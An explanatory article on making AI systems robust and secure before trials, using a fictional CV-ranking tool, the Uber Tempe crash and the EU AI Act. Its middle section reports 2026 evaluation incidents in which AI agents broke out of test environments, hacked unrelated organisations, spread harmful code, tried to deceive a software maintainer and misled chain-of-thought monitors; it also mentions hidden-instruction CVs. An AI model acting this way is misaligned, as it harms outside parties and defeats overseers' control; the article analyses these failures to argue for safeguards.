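# Making AI systems robust and secure before release or trial, and how openness is meant to build trust

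## What do robust, secure, deployed and trusted mean?

Laws, technical standards and ethics codes require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be robust and secure before anyone relies on them. Roughly, a robust system keeps working when conditions change, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks. Some of the rules apply to trials as well as finished products. Under many of them, developers should also be open about how they tested a system, which is meant to give people good reason to trust it. The requirements cover ordinary software, such as a program that sorts job applications, as well as the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

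The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, has a widely used definition of an AI system. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, uses nearly the same wording. The word "infers" is important because most AI systems today apply patterns that a training process drew from examples, whereas a payroll program follows rules that a programmer wrote out. Nobody can tell just by inspecting such an AI system what it will do with an input unlike those examples, so somebody has to test it.

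### Robust, secure and safe

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing as intended when its inputs or surroundings differ from those its developers built it on. Suppose developers used only sharp images to build a program that finds tumours in chest scans, but a hospital's scans are blurred because its scanner is older and some patients move. If the program finds 95 in 100 tumours on sharp scans and 60 in 100 on blurred ones (invented figures), the 35-point drop measures how far it falls short of being robust to blur. Researchers call the mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. The same program might work well on scans that are too dark, so calling a system "robust" is of little use without specifying which changes it is robust to and how far performance may fall before it counts as failure.

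Security means protecting a system, its data and anything it can access from deliberate attack or unauthorised access. Kitson (2026), in *FBI probes cyberattack tied to third party jobs portal*, reported that the FBI was investigating an attack on its recruitment site after a criminal group, ShinyHunters, said it had stolen a vast amount of sensitive data. A portal can process every application correctly and still have them all stolen, and the same is true of an AI tool that holds similar records.

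Safety is harder to define. Participants in a workshop for the US National Science Foundation had no single concise definition, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Some meant limits on what a system may do, such as never letting a car exceed the speed limit. Others were thinking of adversaries, or of the effects on the people and communities who deal with the system. NIST, the US standards agency, borrows a narrower definition from an international standard, in which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under the conditions defined for it. In the broad everyday sense, a safe system does not lead to unacceptable harm, whatever the cause.

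A system can work exactly as designed and still be unsafe. For example, hospital managers might set up a program to propose discharge dates that free as many beds as possible. It reads every record correctly and nobody tampers with it, but some patients go home too early and fall ill again. Tests that blur its inputs or attack its servers would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the goal. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

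The boundaries blur when someone attacks a system through its ordinary inputs. A job applicant who hides instructions to the software in white text on a white page has broken into nothing. The tool's own reading of the file does the damage, which makes this a failure of robustness and of security at once. Writers file such cases differently:

- *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) divides the field by intention. Safety covers unintended failures, such as bugs and badly specified objectives, and security covers deliberate attempts to subvert or manipulate a system or to extract something from it.
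- *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* accepts that division but arranges its chapters by remedy. Robustness goes with safety because many of the same defences serve both, and security goes with privacy because both depend on access rules, encryption and monitoring.
- The commentary in the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* treats resistance to digital attack as a part of robustness, which it describes as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions.
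- The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which advises parliaments, keeps everything under one principle in the IPU's *Ethical principles*. It asks for resilience to failure and resilience to cyberattack, and in either case for a way to get the system back to normal.

Whether harm is accidental or intended affects how people test a system, though the labels themselves matter little. A tester worried about accidents can sample the conditions the system is likely to meet. This is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers look for the one unlikely input that works. A tester worried about attacks therefore starts from a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, with what means and for what purpose. The two problems also overlap in practice. The OECD gives the example of internet-connected cars and home appliances, where poor digital security can put users in physical danger.

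### Where the requirement came from

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, as Smuha recounted in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. The group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it, including transparency and "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a guide from a European research project on data ethics and law, lists the four parts of the robustness requirement: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. A fallback plan sets out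 what happens when the system fails, for instance that a person takes over. Reproducibility means that the system behaves the same way when a test is repeated under the same conditions. The experts wanted developers to take a preventive approach, and to allow for changes in a system's surroundings and for people or other software that might work against it. The guidelines were not binding. After a pilot from June to December 2019, the group turned them into a self-assessment checklist, released in July 2020.

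The OECD's governing council adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, a recommendation, on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the European guidelines. Principle 1.4 asks that AI systems be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, so that they function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. Ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, adding, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the principles. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. Because Principle 1.4 rules out only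 "unreasonable" risks, it accepts that some risk will remain. For the limit on that risk, the OECD points to existing consumer-protection law and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI.

### A tool that ranks job applications

In a fictional example, a software company has built a tool that reads CVs and application forms, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and lists the applicants from highest score to lowest. Recruiters start at the top of the list and stop when they have enough people to interview. One employer has 300 applicants for its current vacancies and wants to try the tool on them before deciding whether to buy it.

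In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources*, a report on its tests of two recruitment platforms. The group found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. The investigators also found little or no explanation of how the software scored CVs.

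In the fictional tool, the model is the part that training produced, which takes in text and outputs a score. The system is the model together with everything that makes it usable, including the upload page, the program that extracts text from a PDF, the database of applications, the login controls and the screen that shows the ranking. Testing the model alone can miss faults elsewhere in the system. If the PDF program scrambles two-column CVs, for example, good candidates will sink down the list, and testing the model on clean text won't reveal why. A safeguard, meaning any technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits or reverses harm, can also sit outside the model. For example, the employer might have a recruiter read a random sample of the lowest-ranked applications.

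Three parties have a stake in the tool. The AI Act uses all three names below, but the European Commission's *Article 3* has separate definitions for only two of them, provider and deployer.

- The **provider** develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on offer under its own name. Here that is the software company. It remains the provider of the tool even if the model inside came from another firm.
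- The **deployer** uses a system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. Here that is the employer. An employer that built a ranking tool for its own hiring would be provider and deployer at once.
- An **affected person** is someone about whom or upon whom the system acts, whether or not they use it. Here that means the 300 applicants, who never touch the tool, did not choose it and may not know it exists.

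The provider knows how it tested the tool but has never seen these applicants. The employer knows the vacancies and the applicants but has to take the provider's testing largely on trust. An applicant usually has neither kind of knowledge. The provider also cannot be sure how the employer will use the product. For example, it may sell the ranking purely as a suggested reading order, but busy recruiters may begin to reject everyone who scores below 50. The European Commission's text calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

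### From development to general release

A system usually reaches the public in stages. Companies name and divide them in different ways, but the order is roughly this:

| Stage | What happens to the job-application tool | Whom or what a failure can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The company gathers past applications and trains the model | No current applicant, though a leak would expose the people in the training data |
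| Laboratory test | Staff run the tool on invented or old applications, on isolated machines | The test results |
| Trial deployment | One employer uses the tool on 300 live applicants for a limited time | Those applicants, their data and the employer's computer systems |
| Limited release | A few chosen employers use the tool, with no fixed end date | Everyone who applies to those employers |
| General release | Any employer can buy the tool | Applicants anywhere, including at firms the company knows nothing about |

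A trial deployment is normally the first time a system's output affects real people or outside systems. For example, someone may miss an interview because of a score. The EU AI Act draws a line at the same point, exempting testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions, according to its text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies.

An AI system can expose people to harm before it reaches a stage called a trial or release. Training data often describes real people, and a thief can steal it long before any trial. A laboratory test can also affect people outside the laboratory if the system is connected to them. For example, if a tool that screens applications can send e-mail, and staff forget to switch that function off, a rehearsal with old applications could send rejection letters to people who applied two years ago. Checking what the system can reach and whose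 cases it is deciding is a safer way to find out who is exposed than relying on what its makers call the exercise.

In everyday speech, a system is "deployed" as soon as somebody uses it in earnest, so a trial is a short deployment with a limited group. The OECD describes a life cycle that runs from planning and data collection through building, testing and deployment to operation and retirement, and notes that the phases often repeat. For example, if the trial shows that the tool ranks older applicants badly, the company may go back to development. The revised version is a different system, and the earlier test results may no longer hold for it.

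### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, or on the organisations behind it, when a failure could harm that person. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a system and its makers that would justify relying on them. Either can exist without the other. A job applicant may trust a tool that scores CVs almost at random, or distrust one that its provider has tested carefully. Trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness is called calibrated trust.

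The 300 applicants have little choice about relying on the tool, because the employer decides whether to use it. Their trust, or lack of it, shows in smaller decisions about whether to apply, how much personal information to give, and whether to ask for a person to review a rejection.

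## Why does an AI system on trial need safeguards?

The employer that wants to try the ranking tool on 300 live applicants might think that precautions can wait. It hasn't bought anything yet, the trial is short, and finding faults is the reason for holding it. The argument that safeguards should come first has four premises:

- What the system does during a trial reaches real people or other organisations' systems.
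- Its makers know less about how it behaves in real use than they will at any later stage.
- Many of the people exposed have not agreed to take part, and some don't know about it.
- Anyone who exposes other people to a risk that they have not accepted, and whose size nobody knows, should first limit the harm it can do.

If all four premises are true, the safeguards must be in place before the first application goes in. The last premise is a moral one, and without it the other three don't imply that anyone ought to do anything. Builders act on it when they hang netting over a pavement before starting work on the wall above. The other premises are factual, and in some trials they are false. If the employer recorded the tool's scores but kept them from its recruiters, no applicant could lose an interview because of a score, and the employer would mainly have to protect the data.

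### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

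Uber had also given up protections that did not depend on its software being right. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The employee driving that night was looking at her phone. Managers could check recordings of their drivers but rarely did. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision.

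Herzberg was a member of the public crossing a road, and nobody had asked her to take part in a test. Uber's engineers did not know about this fault, but they knew the software was unfinished, which was reason enough to keep a second employee in the car. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it put two employees in each car and left Volvo's braking switched on.

### The test incidents of 2026

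In July and August 2026, two AI companies and a government institute reported that AI agents under test had attacked systems unrelated to the tests. An agent is a model connected to tools so it can carry out a task over many steps. These agents were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to exploit weaknesses in a practice target and retrieve hidden data. Developers run such exercises before release to learn how much a model could help a criminal. They regard the exercises as laboratory tests that should not affect anyone outside.

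OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, first disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, confirms that the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that OpenAI's own customers lost none.

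Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither company knew.

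In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. A research model broke into a third organisation's application. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

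On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report*. AISI had run one exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software and to deceive its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, again because of a misconfiguration. Meta later disclosed a similar accident, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

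Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, which its staff found in August while collecting records for an outside reviewer. The set contained a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company reported this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. The scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the four.

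| Tests | Did the testers intend internet access? | When the unauthorised activity began | When the testers stopped the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | No | May | 19 July |
| Anthropic's, built by Irregular | No | January in the fourth case, April in the earliest of the others | 23 July |
| UK AISI's | Yes | 25 July | 28 July |

These delays are the best evidence that safeguards have to come before a trial. Every run had finished by the time anyone at Anthropic looked, so a plan to add protection once a problem appeared would have protected nobody.

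Much of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong, so outside checks are valuable. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reported in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised shared channel, although each was supposed to be working alone.

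Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week includes the intrusion into Hugging Face but not the warning signs of May and June, which are known mainly from OpenAI's own account. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and covers records from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews in which staff may share confidential information.

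Other testers reviewed their own records. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its evaluations.

### What the tests lacked

The environments failed in different ways. OpenAI had isolated its test, but the isolation had a weakness nobody there knew about. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other, and no one checked that the machines were offline. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that all the cases lacked monitoring and that nobody should test without it.

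General security monitoring at UK AISI picked up unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But UK AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself, and it acknowledged that a purpose-built monitor could have caught the behaviour sooner. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a task) in much of its training and in its internal coding agents, but not in the tests in question. It estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

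People, as well as software, could have raised the alarm. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use the internet when it should not have been able to. The managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed.

The instructions had gaps too. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden data. AISI's instructions listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but OpenAI noted that they did not cover what agents could do on the open internet. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a person familiar with the Irregular tests said the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations.

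Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's exercise included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some of its agents broke rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

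### What the makers did not know

Security specialists quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed the incidents on preventable human mistakes. Anthropic at first took a similar view. In July it judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its makers intend, including within the limits they set). Claude's prompt had said that it was in a simulation, and in its chain of thought Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped by itself once it identified its target as real.

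By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing its task even when that could cause harm.

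The new verdict rested partly on experiments. Investigators restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them, and compared what happened:

- **Mythos 5** behaved much the same when the investigators made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to classify them as coming from a real system.
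- **The research model** carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck.
- **Opus 4.7** had correctly identified the target as a real company, and had assumed that the exercise covered it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic conceded that the claims it made in July about what Claude believed, based on what Claude had written, were too strong. The revised verdict is easier to accept because it is less flattering to Anthropic's own product. AISI's researchers independently reached a similar result. In simulated versions of AISI's exercise, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models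 from other companies gave similar results. Real-world behaviour might differ, though.

Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, which is the admission that matters most for the premise about unknown faults. The company had already seen milder forms and described them in the system cards it publishes with its models. But it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its boundaries. So a well-funded developer that was testing for just this kind of danger knew what sort of fault to expect but badly underestimated how severe it would be.

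Rare faults are easy to miss. The six runs that Anthropic reported in July were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. If every run had been equally likely to contain such a fault, someone reading 500 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Yet in AISI's exercise the same model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, a figure repeated in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). How often a system misbehaves depends on its task and on what it can access, and a trial usually changes both.

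A system's faults are even less well known during development than during a trial, but a faulty prototype on an isolated machine can hurt very few people. A trial can also involve a mature product. If 50 employers already use the ranking tool, its makers know a good deal about it, and the employer's trial is mainly for finding out how the tool treats these vacancies and applicants.

An AI system on trial needs safeguards whichever of Anthropic's verdicts was right. If the test environment was at fault, it needed better isolation. Even if the models were at fault and needed better training, isolation would have kept them away from everyone else. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if internet access had been properly blocked. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) makes the general point that a test environment must prevent harm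 whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Whether anyone had agreed

Neither Hugging Face nor the company whose database Claude reached had agreed to be a target, and neither had the software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive. Consent forms would not have helped, because the testers didn't expect any of them to be involved. Only a safeguard that limits what a system can reach protects people the testers haven't thought of.

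In the job-application trial, the employer knows which 300 applicants are exposed, so it could ask them first. Some would feel unable to refuse because they need the job and suspect that refusing would count against them. The employer could reduce this pressure by having recruiters use their usual process to assess anyone who declines. But even willing participants can only accept risks that someone has described to them, and neither the employer nor the provider can yet tell them how often the tool misreads a two-column CV.

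Some trials need few safeguards. If a provider's own staff volunteer to test a hiring tool on their old CVs, and no hiring decision depends on the scores, the trial needs little more than secure storage for the files.

### Objections and replies

Trials bring faults to light, which is a good reason to hold them before a system is safe, but not a reason to hold them without safeguards. A second employee in Uber's car would not have hidden the fault in the software. Monitoring also helps testers learn, since they can't learn from a failure that nobody notices. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January but went unread until August. If someone had caught it at the time, the company could have closed the connection before the incidents that began in April.

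A harder objection is that testers sometimes have to remove safeguards to measure what a system can do. Released models come with filters that block requests for help with hacking. If those filters stay on, a tester learns how well they work but may never find out what the model could do for a criminal who got round them. AISI had switched the filters off for this reason, and had allowed internet access to make the exercise realistic. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, defended the experiment to Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought a purpose-built monitor should have been running.

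The objection is right that filters alter what the tester wants to measure. A locked network, or an alarm that stops a run when an agent leaves its target, alters it much less. Removing the filters also makes the remaining protections more important. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An organisation that tests without those instructions and that software loses a lot of protection and needs to replace it.

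In August Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now runs a program that blocks an action before it takes effect if a model seems to be probing its way out or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program also ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced filters to follow the same rules as its own staff:

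- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each one.
- The model first tries to escape from the empty environment, under close human supervision, and has to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states what is in and out of bounds, phrased as an order. "You should not access the internet" still holds if somebody has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead the model to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.
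- A monitor that has the limits of the exercise watches throughout, and a breach ends the run.

UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all tests where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

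None of these layers is reliable alone. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably detected the behaviour. Another set, which reviews chains of thought afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled those monitors too.

Retraining has not removed the problem either. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% rate is, because the setting really was a simulation.

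Safeguards also take time and money. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until the new rules were ready, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of the training of its next models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Delay can hurt the public too. If self-driving cars eventually crash less often than human drivers, each month without them means more deaths. If a model's testing runs late, attackers may have something similar before the people who defend computer networks can use it.

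But both companies bore these costs after the incidents, along with those of investigations and notifying victims. Uber lost nine months of testing on public roads. Checking that a machine is offline, or adding a sentence to a prompt, would have taken minutes. Stronger isolation and live monitoring are expensive, but they make sense for agents that can break into other people's computers.

A tool that only reads CVs and produces a score needs far fewer safeguards. The employer could keep the tool's e-mail function off and have its recruiters read all 300 applications before they see any scores. At five minutes each, the reading would take 25 hours, some of which the recruiters would have spent anyway.

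## What do laws and standards require before a release or a trial?

In the European Union, the employer and the software company could not settle these precautions entirely between themselves, because the AI Act sets conditions for selling certain systems and for trying them on real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed several duties and opened real-world trials to more kinds of product. Several websites still show the older text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the whole Act with the changes marked.

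### Which systems and tests the AI Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is such a product itself, and the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I require an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, both of which the ranking tool does.

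Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The software company's system would almost certainly not qualify, even though recruiters make the final choice, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Under EU data-protection law, profiling includes using software to evaluate how well someone is likely to do a job.

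Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The company can therefore run the tool on old applications, on an isolated machine, without meeting any of the Act's requirements. It must still obey other EU law, notably on data protection, because those applications describe real people. The exemption no longer applies once the company starts using the tool on the 300 live applicants.

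Under the Act's definition, a test counts as real-world testing if it takes place outside a laboratory or simulation, even if nobody acts on the results. So if the employer records the scores but hides them from its recruiters, the trial probably needs the same permissions as one in which the scores decide who gets an interview. Under the same definition, a trial that meets the legal conditions does not count as putting the tool into service. If a company ignores those conditions, its tool has to meet the requirements for a full release.

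### What a provider must do before release

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable".

The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the provider must choose one and defend it. Article 9(8) limits this freedom a little by requiring the provider to test the system before release at the latest, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. For instance, the company might decide to feed the tool 1,000 CVs in two layouts each and allow no more than 10 to change score by more than five points (invented figures). If 40 change by that much, the tool fails, and the company can't raise the limit to 50 to make it pass. A similar test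 with identical files would catch the inconsistent scoring that Privacy International found.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Applied to the ranking tool, it works roughly like this:

- The company must declare the tool's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for employers. Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that employers can expect, and anything foreseeable that could lower them, such as two-column CVs.
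- The tool must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from people or other software. Backup plans can help. A file that the PDF program can't read could go to a recruiter instead of getting a score of zero.
- If the tool keeps learning after release, the company must guard against feedback loops. A tool that retrains on the people the employer chose to interview is partly learning from its own earlier rankings.
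- The tool must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its results. The Act lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A CV with hidden instructions is an input of that second kind.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level in each case. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in "harmonised standards", but these are late. A provider that follows them may presume that it complies with the Act. A product that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, also counts as meeting the matching security requirements in Article 15.

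For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own system before release. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, only biometric systems on the list, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessment body. The ranking tool's maker would compile the evidence, sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and start selling. National authorities could inspect the product later.

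An official therefore has to approve a trial on 300 applicants, while the company itself certifies a product that may go on to score millions. There is some logic to this, because by release the provider must have finished the testing and documentation that a trial helps to produce. But it is still odd that the outside check comes at the stage that exposes the fewest people.

### Trying the ranking tool on 300 applicants

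Article 60 governs trials that a provider runs before release, alone or with a deployer. Its fourth paragraph has eleven conditions, and a trial must meet all of them. Suppose the tool is not yet on sale anywhere. (If 50 employers already use it, a trial at one more is ordinary use, and the requirements for released systems apply instead.)

The company first writes a testing plan, which covers the trial's aims, method, place, length and participants, and how staff will monitor it. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the trial will take place. The authority must approve both the plan and the trial. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved, unless national law does not provide for tacit approval.

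This is a weak point because an authority with too few staff could let a trial go ahead without anyone having read the plan. EU legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act. A plan for the ranking tool could look harmless at a glance but omit, for example, who will read the lowest-ranked applications.

The company must also register the trial in an EU database and obtain a unique number for it. Under Article 71(4), only the authorities and the Commission can read the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. Police, migration and border-control trials go into a secure section that is never public. An applicant who has the number can quote it in a complaint but may not be able to read the entry.

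Three more conditions concern the organisations involved:

- The company must have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU, so that the authorities have somebody to pursue.
- It may send the trial's data outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. This affects the ranking tool if its model runs on American servers.
- It must tell the employer everything relevant to the decision to take part, provide instructions for use, and sign an agreement on who does what. The agreement is the natural place to say that the employer's recruiters will read all 300 applications.

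#### Consent

Under Article 61, each applicant must freely give informed consent before taking part. The company must explain the trial's aims and length, any inconvenience it may involve, how to ask for a score to be reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. It must also explain that applicants can refuse, or leave at any time, without being disadvantaged or having to give a reason. It must date and record the consent and give each applicant a copy. Anyone who leaves can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, though leaving does not undo what the tool has already done.

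A line in the small print of the application form would not be enough to obtain consent. A form that lets people apply only if they accept the tool would not be enough either, because anyone who refused would lose the chance of a job. So the employer must keep its usual process open to those who decline, and to anyone who changes their mind halfway through.

The Act lets police run a law-enforcement trial without consent if asking for it would make the trial impossible and neither the trial nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people involved. The police must delete the personal data afterwards. This exception might cover a tool for spotting suspects in recorded video, if officers only compared its output with cases they had already solved. It would not cover a tool for ranking applicants for police jobs, because the Act defines law enforcement as preventing, investigating, detecting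 or prosecuting crime, or carrying out sentences.

#### Running the trial

Suitably qualified people from both the company and the employer must oversee the trial, and they must have the time, training and authority to do it properly. A junior recruiter who can see the scores but isn't allowed to ignore them would not meet this condition. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection. For example, if illness explains a five-year gap in someone's CV, the employer might have a recruiter read that application whatever its score.

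It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the tool's output effectively. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers on Monday and hires one of them on Friday, correcting the score of the person in 60th place a week later is too late to change who gets the job. To meet the condition, the employer would have to delay its decisions until a recruiter had reviewed the ranking, or keep some interview places free.

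The trial may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months without a second approval, but it must first notify the authority and explain why.

#### If something goes wrong

National authorities can demand information about a trial and make unannounced inspections. The company must report any serious incident to them, generally within 15 days of learning of it, and must act at once to limit the harm. If it cannot, it must suspend or end the trial. It also needs a procedure for recalling the tool quickly.

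For a hiring tool, the important part of the definition of a serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Marking women down for taking maternity leave would very likely qualify, because EU equality law forbids it. Misreading one applicant's two-column CV, so that the person misses an interview, probably would not. The second fault could be far more common, though, so the testing plan should cover how staff will handle errors too small to report.

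The company is liable under existing EU and national law for damage that the trial causes, but Article 60 gives applicants no new right to compensation. Someone who missed an interview would still have to show what the missed chance was worth, which is hard when 299 other people wanted the same jobs. When the trial ends, the company reports the outcome to the authority.

### Sandboxes and physical products

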